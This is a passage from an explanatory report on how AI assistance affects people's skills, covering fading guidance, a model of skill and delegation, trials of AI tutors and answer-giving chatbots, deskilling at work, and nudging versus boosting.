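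The car can also steer without a learner model. If it brakes only when the distance to the line equals the true stopping distance of 50 metres, it won't interfere with a driver who starts braking at 55 metres. It will stop a driver who would have waited until 35 metres, although that driver loses the 5-metre margin. This protects both drivers however badly the car misjudges their beliefs, but only if the 50-metre figure is right.

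## How reliance on help changes skill

If a car brakes early on every wet road for five years without showing the driver that it is doing so, the driver can make hundreds of stops without learning how much distance the car needs to stop. If the car had shown when it was braking and helped a little less each winter, the driver could have learned this from the same stops.

In 2007, education researchers Koedinger and Aleven gave the name *assistance dilemma* to the problem of how a teaching program should balance giving and withholding help so that students learn the most. Help lets students move on when they are truly stuck, as McLaren notes in *The Assistance Dilemma And Discovery Learning*, but too much leaves them nothing to work out. VanLehn and colleagues (2007) describe a 1975 study in which Wood and Middleton watched tutors teach young children to assemble a puzzle. Children learned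 most from tutors who gave just enough information for the next move. Three tutors mostly showed children the whole assembly and asked them to repeat it, an approach Wood and Middleton called "disastrous".

In a passage quoted in LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, Koedinger and Aleven argue that the best amount of help depends on the goal of the lesson and on what the student already knows. They don't expect either direct instruction or discovery to be better in general.

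### Guidance during practice

Help can slow learning by hiding the errors people learn from. In the earlier example, a driver who corrects a quarter of any difference they notice needs 11 ordinary stops to bring an estimate of 30 metres to within a metre of the true distance, 50 metres. If the car secretly brakes early and hides 80% of the difference, the first stop seems only 4 metres longer than expected, and the driver needs 59 stops to get equally close.

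*Fading*, the gradual withdrawal of help, is a compromise. If the car hides 80% of the difference at the first stop, 70% at the second and so on down to zero, the driver needs 15 stops. The help is greatest at the start, when the driver's error is largest.

A similar idea from research on how people learn movements, the *guidance hypothesis*, predicts that constant guidance improves performance during practice but worsens it once the guidance stops. *Acoustic spectral feedback in vocal learning*, a review of research on voice training, suggests that learners rely on the feedback signal instead of building an internal model of the movement.

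*Learning and Performance with Gesture Guides* (Anderson and Bischof, 2013) tested this with 36 people who learned to draw four pen gestures on a screen. Each person drew every gesture 60 times with one of four guides. After each attempt, everyone saw their own line on top of the correct one. Fifteen minutes after practice ended, and again after about 24 hours, they drew the gestures from memory with no guide or feedback.

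| Guide | What people saw while drawing | Error in practice | Error in later tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static tracing | A full-size gesture to trace | Lowest | Higher |
| Dynamic tracing | A full-size gesture that adjusted to the pen's position | Second lowest | Higher |
| Fading | A gesture to trace that vanished earlier as practice went on | Second highest | Lower |
| Crib notes | A half-size picture in the corner | Highest | Lower |

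The choice of guide explained an estimated 45% of the variation in accuracy during practice and 9% in the later tests, where the ranking of the guides had reversed. The later difference was only just significant (p = 0.049) and the groups had about nine people each, so the evidence is weak. Drawing with crib notes took no longer than tracing, so Anderson and Bischof doubt that extra effort explains the result. They note that people using the dynamic guide seemed to ignore the correction they saw after each attempt.

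In pilot studies, Anderson and Bischof also tried delaying the guide, hoping that people would gradually stop relying on it. Many waited for it, sometimes for more than a second, although they knew they didn't need to use it. An assistant may therefore have to withdraw its help gradually rather than leave users to wean themselves off it. This is harder outside the laboratory, where nobody knows how many attempts a person will make. Anderson and Bischof suggest counting how often someone has used the guide for each gesture. A car would similarly have to count stops on wet roads, because drivers don't learn to brake in the rain by driving on dry ones.

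Physical guidance can have the same drawback. In *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite (1994) had people practise moving to a target. Some received physical guidance and others received information about their results, and each kind of help was either frequent or gradually reduced. People who had frequent physical guidance remembered the movement worst.

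However, the evidence for the guidance hypothesis as a whole is weaker than its place in textbooks suggests. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, combined 61 papers with 2,228 participants. They found no significant benefit from giving people feedback after only some of their attempts, and judged most of the studies far too small. Their analysis covers feedback given after an attempt, whereas a tracing guide or a braking car changes the attempt itself. But some results for help during the attempt also go against the hypothesis. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, people who learned an arm movement with the help of sounds remembered it better if they had heard the sounds on every attempt instead of on half of them.

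The effect of help may depend on the skill. *A robotic wheelchair trainer* reports that a joystick that physically guided children helped them learn to steer, and suggests that such guidance is good for teaching timing, such as when to begin a turn. Braking is also partly a matter of timing, so a driver who feels the car brake 55 metres from the line might learn from it. Guidance may be less useful for teaching spatial accuracy. In *It Pays to Go Off-Track*, people who practised tracing a curve with a device that increased their errors learned to trace it more accurately than people whose device reduced their errors, but no more accurately than people who practised with neither.

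### When skill and reliance change together

In these experiments, the researchers decided how much help people got. Elsewhere, people often choose for themselves, and may use a tool more when it does better than they do. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model someone who faces a stream of similar tasks, does some alone and delegates the rest to an AI. The person's skill θ and the fraction of tasks they delegate, p, both lie between 0 and 1. They change at these rates:

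dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the skill equation, the term (1 − p)(1 − θ) is the gain from practice, which is large when the person does most tasks alone and still has a lot to learn. The term Δpθ is the loss from disuse, which grows with the fraction of tasks delegated (p), the person's current skill (θ) and the strength of the decay (Δ). The factor θ(1 − θ) slows the change as skill nears 0 or 1, which keeps skill within that range.

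In the delegation equation, θₐ is the AI's skill, and the two squared terms are the expected errors of the person and the AI. People delegate more when their own error is larger than the AI's, and less when it is smaller. The parameter κ sets how quickly delegation changes, and the factor p(1 − p) keeps the fraction p between 0 and 1.

Suppose someone always delegates the same fraction of tasks. Their skill settles where the gain from practice equals the loss from disuse, which is at

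θ = (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp).

With half of all tasks delegated and a decay strength of 2, the person's skill settles at 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third. Delegating a tenth of the tasks leaves a skill of 0.82, and delegating nine tenths leaves 0.05. The person's initial skill does not affect these final levels.

If delegation adapts, there are two stable outcomes, full skill with no delegation and no skill with complete delegation, and the starting point determines which one a person reaches. Take two people whose skill is 0.5, the same as the AI's, with Δ still at 2. One delegates 30% of tasks, so practice outweighs decay, and this person becomes better than the AI, delegates less and improves further. The other delegates 40%, so decay outweighs practice, and this person falls behind the AI and delegates more. At this level of skill, the dividing line is delegating one third of tasks.

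The dividing line is lower for less skilled people, so a novice who delegates only a little at the start can end up with no skill. Experts can delegate more without losing their skill, but they too will eventually lose it if they delegate heavily enough.

A better AI enlarges the set of starting points that end in low skill, because people must be more skilled before they have a reason to stop delegating. Suppose the AI's skill rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The person who started at a skill of 0.5 and delegated 30% of their tasks still improves at first, but the AI does better than they do, so they delegate more. Once they delegate about a third of their tasks, their skill starts to fall, and they end up delegating everything. Huang and Vishnoi prove that for any starting point with less than full skill and some delegation, some AI is good enough to have this effect.

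One proposed way to prevent this is to make delegating each task seem less attractive. In the example, adding 0.09 to the AI's expected error of 0.16 makes people treat it like the weaker AI, whose error was 0.25. The person who delegated 30% then reaches full skill. Overestimating the AI's skill has the opposite effect, because people delegate more than its performance justifies.

Huang and Vishnoi offer the model as a description of possible patterns and have not calibrated it to people. They illustrate their method for estimating its parameters only on synthetic data. Some of its conclusions also depend on strong assumptions. For example, they prove that anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI will eventually perform worse with it than they would have without it. But in the model, unaided practice always leads to perfect skill eventually, so every learner would have overtaken the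 AI. Someone who could never become as good as the AI might perform better by always delegating to it.

The results also depend on the assumption that people learn nothing from tasks they delegate. In another version of the model, people learn from the AI's work at a rate β. Complete delegation then leaves them with a skill of βθₐ/(β + Δ) instead of zero. With an AI skill θₐ of 0.9 and a decay strength Δ of 2, their skill is 0.18 if β is 0.5 and 0.68 if β is 6. A car that brakes without the driver noticing would have a β near zero, while a car that explains each stop might have a much higher β. The model still has two stable outcomes, but the low-skill outcome may be fairly harmless if people learn a lot by watching.

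### Support that leaves room to learn

An assistant can also try to help without taking away the practice. Bragg and Brunskill (2020), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, call this *learning-compatible performance support*. Their algorithm, Stochastic Q Bumpers, compares the long-run value of the learner's action with that of the best one:

ΔQ = Q(s, best action) − Q(s, learner's action).

If the difference is below a threshold, the program lets the learner's action stand. Above the threshold, it overrides the learner with a probability proportional to ΔQ. A car using this rule would let the driver brake a little late on an empty road and feel the result, but would almost certainly intervene if the driver braked late when approaching a stationary lorry.

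*On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (Tan, Koleczek and colleagues, 2021) instead limits the number of overrides, either with a fixed budget or with a penalty for each one, mainly to let users feel in control. A strict budget would be a poor choice for a car, which might have no overrides left when it needs one to prevent a crash.

Bragg and Brunskill's algorithm assumes that the learner improves the way a particular kind of computer program does. *Proximal State Nudging*, the method behind the driving study with 60 people mentioned earlier, avoids this assumption. It builds on *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025), which used shared control to find the driving subskills a learner was ready to improve. The newer method estimates how much better people do with help than without it in each situation. A small difference suggests the situation is either too easy or too hard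 to learn much from. The program guides people towards situations where the difference is large, then reduces its share of the control there so that they can tell which results they caused. Because it helps less where help improves the result most, the program also has to give weight to performance when it plans.

The 60 people took part in two studies, one on racing and one on parallel parking, with about ten people per method in each. In the racing study, lap times improved about five times as much with this method as with ordinary shared control, in which the software had 80% of the control. Lap times improved even more among people who practised alone. But they crashed about twice as often during practice, and their driving gained less in smoothness than it did with the new method. In the parking study, the sevenfold advantage over ordinary shared control came from tests at a starting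 angle that people hadn't practised. The experiments lasted about an hour, so they don't show whether the gains persisted.

### Skills that people can afford to lose

Drivers once had to pump the brake pedal on slippery roads to keep the wheels from locking. Anti-lock brakes now do this for them, and few people regret the lost skill. Anderson and Bischof likewise recommend heavy guidance for interfaces that people use only occasionally. *Proximal State Nudging* gives two reasons to preserve a skill: people may value the skill itself, as in racing, or may have to take over when the machine fails. If neither applies, the time it takes to practice the skill is probably better spent on something else.

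This stops being true if the AI fails too often, and how often is too often depends on how good people could become without it. Suppose, in Huang and Vishnoi's terms, that practice can raise someone's skill to at most 0.8, giving an expected error of 0.04, and that the AI's skill is 0.9, giving an error of 0.01. Someone who delegates everything has no skill left, so their error is 1 whenever the AI is unavailable, but they still do better on average than someone who practises if the AI is unavailable for less than about 3% of tasks. This comparison leaves out the time they save, which they could spend on other skills. Huang and Vishnoi's model can't capture that benefit because even its two-skill version has a single level of delegation for both skills.

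The calculation changes if people need the skill to use the AI well, for instance to write a good prompt. Suppose the quality of delegated work is the average of the person's skill and the AI's, and the AI's skill is 0.9. Someone whose skill is 0.8 gets work of quality 0.85, but someone who has lost the skill gets only 0.45. Complete delegation is then worse than working alone at 0.8, even if the AI is always available. Automatic braking doesn't have this problem, since it works just as well for a driver who doesn't know the car's stopping distance.

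## What people can do after the help is removed

Huang and Vishnoi's equations describe how delegation could erode a skill, but they contain no data from people. Researchers can measure the effect directly by giving one group an AI, taking it away and testing everyone without it. They have run many such trials since 2023, mostly with students and chatbots. Some found clear losses and others clear gains, and much of the disagreement comes from what each trial compared. Some AIs gave answers while others gave only hints, and researchers have compared both kinds with textbooks, human tutors and other software.

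An AI that hands over the answer comes closest to steering, because it improves the result by doing the person's work for them. The two still differ, because someone who can't subtract fractions may have no particular false belief about them, and someone who asks for the answer has chosen to delegate. No assistant in these trials identified a mistaken belief and worked around it, as the car does when it brakes early for a driver who expects to stop in 30 metres. The trials measure what people fail to learn when a machine does their work, which is only one possible drawback of steering.

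### Answers or hints

The best-known trial, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), took place at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students worked on practice problems and took an exam without laptops, books or notes. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

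Classes differed only in the help they had while practising. All of them had textbooks and notes. Some also had GPT Base, a chat program that used OpenAI's GPT-4 model and would give the answer to anyone who asked. Others had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with hidden instructions to offer hints and keep the answer back. After adjustment for earlier grades and other differences, the average scores were:

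| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Compared with the textbook group, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower on the exam. Students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same on the exam. GPT Tutor's hints prevented the harm but apparently didn't help students learn more than they would have from a textbook. Given the margin of error, the effect of GPT Tutor on exam scores could be anywhere from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 2.

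Teachers had also given GPT Tutor the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, whereas GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time. Its wrong answers might have caused the lower exam scores, so Bastani and colleagues looked at the practice problems where it made more logical errors. Students with GPT Base did much worse on those problems in practice, but not significantly worse on the matching exam problems. This suggests the main problem was copying. Newer models rarely get school mathematics wrong, so a student who copies today will get an even better practice score.

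Students didn't notice the effect. Those with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as the textbook group, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said they had tested a single tool with fairly simple instructions (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). A better tutor might have produced a gain.

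A newer trial, *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), compared ways of offering AI help to 334 university students preparing for an economics exam that rewarded good results. Some had only a textbook, some could use an AI tutor after a period of reading, and some could use the tutor from the start. Unrestricted access improved learning, according to a summary of the trial, *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*. Both AI groups used a program meant for tutoring, so this doesn't contradict the Turkish result. Making students wait for help may matter less than what they get when they ask.

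*AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a trial that compared a teaching system with two simpler uses of a language model, as a plain assistant and in the role of a teacher. People who learned with the system gained 0.56 standard deviations more than people with the plain assistant, enough to move an average learner from the 50th percentile to the 71st. Their advantage over people who had the model as a teacher was 0.34 standard deviations, which was small enough to be due to chance. The groups were small and the test came straight after the lesson. Still, an elaborate teaching system can look impressive next to a plain assistant when much of its advantage might come from asking the model to teach.

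### Answers or no AI

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments of about 15 minutes each, with 1,222 participants in all. People in the AI groups had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar and could get a complete solution by typing "answer?". The AI couldn't mislead anyone, because the researchers had given it the correct solutions.

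In the first experiment, people worked through 12 fraction problems, some with an AI and others alone. Those with the AI then lost it without warning, and everyone tried three more problems. People who had been using the AI solved 57% of these, while people who had worked alone solved 74%.

This gap is unreliable because of how the researchers excluded people. They dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass that test by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. If everyone they excluded had solved none of the last three problems, both groups would have averaged about 55%.

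Liu and colleagues corrected this in the second experiment by giving everyone three easy problems before the AI appeared and basing exclusions on those, which removed similar shares of the two groups (12% and 13%). They also gave the control group a sidebar of solutions people had already seen, and removed it at the same moment as the AI. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77% (p = 0.019). This gap is a third of the original one, but the evidence for it is much better. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% for the AI group and 89% for the control group.

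The AI groups had missed some practice and may also have stopped trying, but fifteen minutes with a chatbot can't have erased anyone's knowledge of fractions. In the reading experiment, the AI group skipped 8% of the final questions, compared with 1% in the control group. In the second fraction experiment, the AI group skipped 10% and the control group 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would account for only about half of the gap in scores in either experiment. People were paid the same however well they did, so they had little reason to try once the AI was gone. Students facing a graded exam might try harder, although the Turkish students had grades at stake and still did worse.

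In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used. Half of them had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The AI group finished the tasks only about two minutes faster, which was not a significant difference.

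The largest gap was on questions about debugging. The developers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned to find them. The quiz had no code-writing questions, so the AI group's scores may overstate or understate how well they could write code. The researchers had also told everyone to finish as fast as possible, which encourages copying.

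Ordinary access to AI doesn't always lead to worse results. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes let some students but not others use AI in a supervised study session, then tested everyone without it. Scores rose by 1.02 standard deviations among students without access to AI, and by about a quarter more among those with access. Some students broke the rules, and excluding them reduced the estimated benefit of access to as little as 0.15 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers defined rule-breaking.

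Differences in how people used the AI may explain why this trial found a gain and Shen and Tamkin found a loss. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that the benefit in Contractor and Reyes's trial was concentrated among students who used the AI to explain concepts. Students who had it write text for them lost their gains once it was removed. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's study had much more reason to hand over the work, because they had a deadline and a task the AI could finish for them.

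### What people ask for

In the second fraction experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. The remaining 12%, who said they had not used the AI, solved 89%. The AI can't explain their higher score if they didn't use it, so they were probably better at fractions to begin with, or more motivated. Scores on the three easy problems at the start did not differ significantly between the groups, but so short a test would miss a moderate difference. People who asked for answers may likewise have been weaker or less interested than those who asked for hints, so their lower score may not be the result of asking for answers.

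Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their developers and sorted the ones with AI into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
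| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people in the first and last rows all let the AI write the code, but those in the last row spent a few more minutes asking how it worked and scored more than twice as high on the quiz. There were only two of them, though, and they chose to ask. The people who had the AI fix their errors were the slowest and scored lowest, so relying on the AI didn't save them time.

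Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, measured similar habits in larger groups. In their main study, 111 people played the end of a game of Othello with an AI coach that would reveal the best move if asked, then played two similar positions alone. Players who explained their own thinking to the coach more often did better alone (a correlation of 0.36), while those who asked what to play more often did worse (−0.22). During the assisted game, players who asked what to play more often scored better, and thinking aloud made no difference.

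A correlation of 0.36 is moderate, and means that how often people thought aloud accounts for about 13% of the variation in how they ranked afterwards. The link remained after the researchers allowed for differences in skill, using each player's first move, recorded before the coach appeared, and players' ratings of their own ability. They acknowledge that some people may engage more with any puzzle, and so might both talk more and play better.

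The Othello study also included 100 people who never had the coach. Players with the coach averaged 27.3 of the 64 discs in the assisted game, compared with 21.5 for people playing alone. In the next two games, without the coach, their advantage was only 0.25 discs, which could easily be chance. Players who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages were the only group that clearly beat people who had never had help, by 1.78 discs. So in this experiment an AI willing to give answers did no measurable harm on average, and some of its users may have learned from it.

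The way people word a message changes how an assistant replies. Li and colleagues showed this in a controlled comparison by rewording real messages from players. The AI gave more direct answers when the messages were reworded as direct requests for a move, and described the position more when they were reworded as questions about the last move. It is still unknown whether these different replies would make anyone a better player.

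To find out, researchers would have to control what kind of help people get, as Bastani and colleagues did with hints. Most trials randomize only whether people have the AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), for example, people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, and people who hadn't asked solved 3.86. People who find puzzles hard have more reason to ask for help, so those who asked may have solved fewer because they were less skilled to begin with.

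### AI tutors in ordinary courses

In a laboratory, people use the AI because they have little else to do. Schools and universities are a harder test, and results there have been mixed.

The most encouraging trial, reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), involved 7,200 students between spring 2025 and spring 2026. Instructors in statistics, data analysis and similar subjects designed AI tools for their own classes, and the researchers randomly chose which classes would start at once and which would wait a term. Students then took exams without AI, usually on paper and under supervision. Compared with earlier years, scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more in the classes with AI than in those still waiting, with each class counted equally, and by 0.32 more with each student counted equally. The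 95% intervals were wide, at 0.02 to 0.51 and 0.06 to 0.59.

The tools included practice tutors, simulations, characters for students to interview, and chatbots that asked guiding questions. Most instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer. Li and colleagues attribute the gains to letting instructors fit the tools to their classes, and contrast this with trials, such as the Turkish one, in which researchers imposed a single program. Hamsa Bastani and Sungu worked on both that trial and the study by Li and colleagues.

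Their explanation is plausible, but the trial did not compare instructors' designs with a standard tutor. Instructors who spend weeks designing a tool may also rethink the rest of the course, and because they usually set the exam, they can build a tool that prepares students for it. The researchers can't tell which kinds of tool worked. That is the most important thing to know for teaching as this report defines it, because a program that helps students find their course notes is unlikely to correct many false beliefs.

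*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. Students who were behind in mathematics already had a daily session of extra help. In randomly chosen grades, they spent it on Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, and could consult its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints but not answers. Their scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year more than those of students in the other grades, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

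The AI may not have caused even this small gain. Students in the programme did about 30 minutes more practice on Khan Academy each week, and other research on the website suggests that this extra practice would have produced a similar gain without Khanmigo. Nearly all the students tried Khanmigo, but the typical student sent it no messages on two thirds of the days they practised, and consulted it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made mistakes. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, and most of the others were very short replies or clicks on suggested prompts.

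Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that a keen student could use Khanmigo as a good tutor but that most students don't. Other programs have had the same problem. LA School Report describes a study of an AI tutor that students were supposed to use for half an hour twice a week. They averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

When the tutoring does take place, AI tutors compare well with people. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, to different AI tutors, and these students improved about as much as those with human tutors. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, 165 students at five British secondary schools were tutored by text chat. In some sessions, an AI drafted the messages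 and a human tutor checked each one before sending it. Students in these sessions did at least as well as those with human tutors alone. Oreopoulos and Low also cite a trial in Ghana in which two sessions a week with a mathematics chatbot raised scores by about 0.36 standard deviations.

The amount of tutoring students actually received therefore explains much of the difference between these trials. In the British trial, a chat opened automatically when a student's answer revealed a misconception. In Tennessee, students had to notice that they were confused and decide to ask. A driver who is wrongly sure that the car stops in 30 metres would rarely ask, because they have no reason to.

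The same tutor could also produce a large effect in one trial and a small one in another just because the trials used different comparison groups and tests. Some of the Tennessee students without Khanmigo were using other practice software, so the trial compared one kind of computer-aided practice with a mixture of alternatives. Its test covered mathematics in general, and scores on such a test are harder to raise than scores on an exam about the material just taught.

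### How long the effects last

The table lists the main trials by how soon people took the test. Differences are in standard deviations, and a minus sign means that people who had used the AI did worse without it.

| Trial | Help compared | When people took the test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT Base or textbook only | Same session | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT Tutor or textbook only | Same session | −0.01 |
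| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | AI with answers or no AI | Immediately | −0.20 |
| Shen and Tamkin | Coding assistant or no AI | Immediately | −0.74 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Ordinary AI or no AI | Same session | +0.27 |
| Li and colleagues, 19 universities | Instructors' own tools or usual course | Course exams | +0.26 to +0.32 |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Khan Academy with tutor or usual help | Every term | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |

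All the clear losses appeared in tests given within minutes of using the AI, and both long trials found gains. These results don't show that the losses fade, because the long trials used programs designed for teaching, while the losses came from AIs that would do the work on request. Testing so soon can also miss harm that builds up slowly, such as a student giving up the habit of working things out.

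The few studies that follow users of answer-giving AI for longer are discouraging. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 randomized trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had done coursework with ChatGPT showed a lasting loss in performance. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines millions of exercises on a commercial mathematics website over nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared. Students spent less time on the problems and learned less from them. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so the researchers inferred its effect by comparing problems that chatbots could easily solve with other problems, and supervised work with unsupervised work. Some other change that affected the same kinds of work at the same time might explain the results, but an experiment on this scale would be very hard to run.

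Gains can also fade. When Contractor and Reyes tested their students again a week later, everyone had forgotten some of the material, and the AI group's advantage was smaller but still present. A driver may need to remember a lesson about wet roads through a dry summer, and a test after one week gives little evidence of whether they would.

Most of these trials also test skills very close to the ones people practised. The Turkish exam problems were near copies of the practice problems, and the Othello positions called for the same kind of strategy. For the driver, a comparable test would be another stop on the same road. A harder test would use a hill or a hired van, where teaching should help most if the case for it is right. In 2025, Fan and colleagues published one of the few trials to measure whether skills carry over to new situations. Among its 117 participants, ChatGPT improved people's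 essays but made no detectable difference to how much they learned or how well they applied it elsewhere.

Fan and colleagues also measured motivation and found no difference in how much people enjoyed the task for its own sake, although people with ChatGPT checked their own work less. In the 19-university trial, the AI tools had no detectable effect on students' engagement or satisfaction with the course. So apart from the skipped questions in Liu and colleagues' experiments, there is little evidence that using AI makes people less willing to work. People in those experiments had just lost the AI, and nobody measured whether they still gave up more easily the next day.

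### Skills at work

Employees often have more reason than students to care about the result and less to care about learning. Shen and Tamkin describe two studies in which AI improved people's work only while they had it. In one, by Wu and colleagues, people wrote better emails, posts and performance reviews with AI but kept none of the improvement in later tasks they did alone. In the other, Wiles and colleagues compared AI to an exoskeleton, because consultants without technical training could do data science with it but not after it was removed.

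These consultants apparently gained no lasting skill, which is different from losing one. That may be acceptable to an employer who can always provide the AI. It is more worrying when people need the skill to check the AI's work. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's trial were weakest at finding faults in code, a skill they would need to supervise an AI that writes it.

Doctors can lose skills they already have. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, who examined how well doctors perform colonoscopies without AI after a period of using it, and warned that their skills may decline. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for growths in the bowel, and AI can point out ones they might miss. The study is closer to the driver's situation than any classroom trial, because it involved experienced people who had been using automatic help in a task where a missed signal can be fatal.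 But the study was observational, so it can't rule out the effects of other changes over the same period, such as a different mix of patients or a heavier workload.

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes experts who get worse because they stop practising from novices who never become good. Shen and Tamkin note that less experienced people in call centres, consulting and legal work usually improve the most with an AI assistant. Their employer sees good results and may have no reason to suspect a problem. A hospital can compare an experienced doctor's unassisted performance now with their performance before the AI arrived. A novice who has always had the AI has no such record, so the hospital can find out what they have missed only by comparing them with people who trained without it.

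## Who should choose the kind of help, and how assistants choose now

A novice doctor who has always worked with an AI may never have agreed to go without the skill it replaced. The developer designed the program and the hospital bought it, so they chose the kind of help for the doctor. Public policy researchers have debated *nudging* and *boosting* for two decades, including when it is acceptable to make such choices for other people.

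A nudge arranges people's options so that they tend to pick a particular one, while leaving them free to pick another. For example, an employer enrolls its staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. A boost improves people's ability to choose for themselves, for instance by teaching them to read medical statistics. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017), in *Nudging and Boosting*, suggest removing the intervention to tell them apart. If people return to their old behavior, it was probably a nudge, and if the new behavior lasts, it was probably a boost. This test is much like measuring unassisted performance.

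Most nudges are steering and most boosts are teaching, but the match isn't exact. A road sign that gives stopping distances on wet roads teaches drivers, yet it counts as an "educative" nudge. A car that brakes without letting the driver override it isn't a nudge, because it leaves the driver no choice.

### The argument for nudging

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, argue roughly as follows:

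1. People often make choices that they would change if they had complete information, unlimited ability to think and perfect willpower.
2. Someone has to decide how to present the options, and the presentation affects what people choose.
3. A helpful presentation coerces nobody, as long as people can easily choose something else.

They conclude that whoever presents the options should do so in the way that leaves people best off.

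Their example for the second premise is a cafeteria whose customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. The director could put the healthiest food first, arrange the food at random, or try to make the customers as fat as possible. The director can't simply give customers what they would have chosen anyway, because what they choose depends on the order. Similarly, if a driver asks an assistant how much distance the car needs to stop, any reply will include some facts and leave out others.

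But even if this premise is true and the director can't avoid influencing the customers, the director could do so with a sign that explains which food is healthy. The third premise is also doubtful when people don't notice the nudge. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff point out that someone may know about a default without realizing how it changes their behavior. A driver who doesn't know that the car brakes early can't decide to switch the feature off.

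### The argument for boosting

The case for boosting also has three main premises:

1. People can learn to make better decisions, often in a few hours or less.
2. They can use what they have learned anywhere, including where nobody is trying to help them.
3. A boost needs the learner's cooperation, so it has to be open, and people can refuse it.

If these are true, boosting respects people's autonomy more than nudging does and gives them a benefit that lasts.

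*When to consider boosting* (Hertwig, 2017) supports the first premise with an example about cancer screening. About 6.3% of men in a certain group have prostate cancer. The test detects 21% of these cancers and gives a false alarm in 6% of healthy men. Many doctors can't work out from these percentages how likely a man who tests positive is to have cancer. Counts make this easier. Out of 1,000 men, 63 have cancer and 13 of them test positive, while 56 of the 937 healthy men also test positive. So only 13 of the 69 men with a positive result, or 19%, have cancer. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer trained people to turn percentages into counts in less than two hours, and those people did just as well 15 weeks later.

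The second premise matters most when other people are trying to exploit the user. Arranging a school cafeteria well doesn't change what children buy on the way home, but a patient who understands risk can recognise a misleading drug advert that no regulator has checked. A driver who knows the stopping distance is also safer in a hire car that wasn't designed with wet roads in mind.

However, the third premise doesn't hold for all teaching by machines. The robot arm in Tian and colleagues' study taught people by exaggerating its drift, and a car could teach by selecting unusually long stops from its records. Neither method requires learners to know they are being taught. The argument that boosting respects autonomy depends on boosting being open, so it wouldn't apply to a hidden lesson.

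Boosts also need time and motivation. Hertwig concedes that nudging is likely to work better when people lack the ability or the will to learn. Boosts are not always voluntary either. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff admit that putting them in a compulsory school curriculum would reduce students' autonomy. Even when people can refuse, someone else may have decided what they should learn. *Are Health Nudges (Dis)Empowering?* describes boosts as clearly empowering but notes that some such programmes come from professionals or politicians, without public participation.

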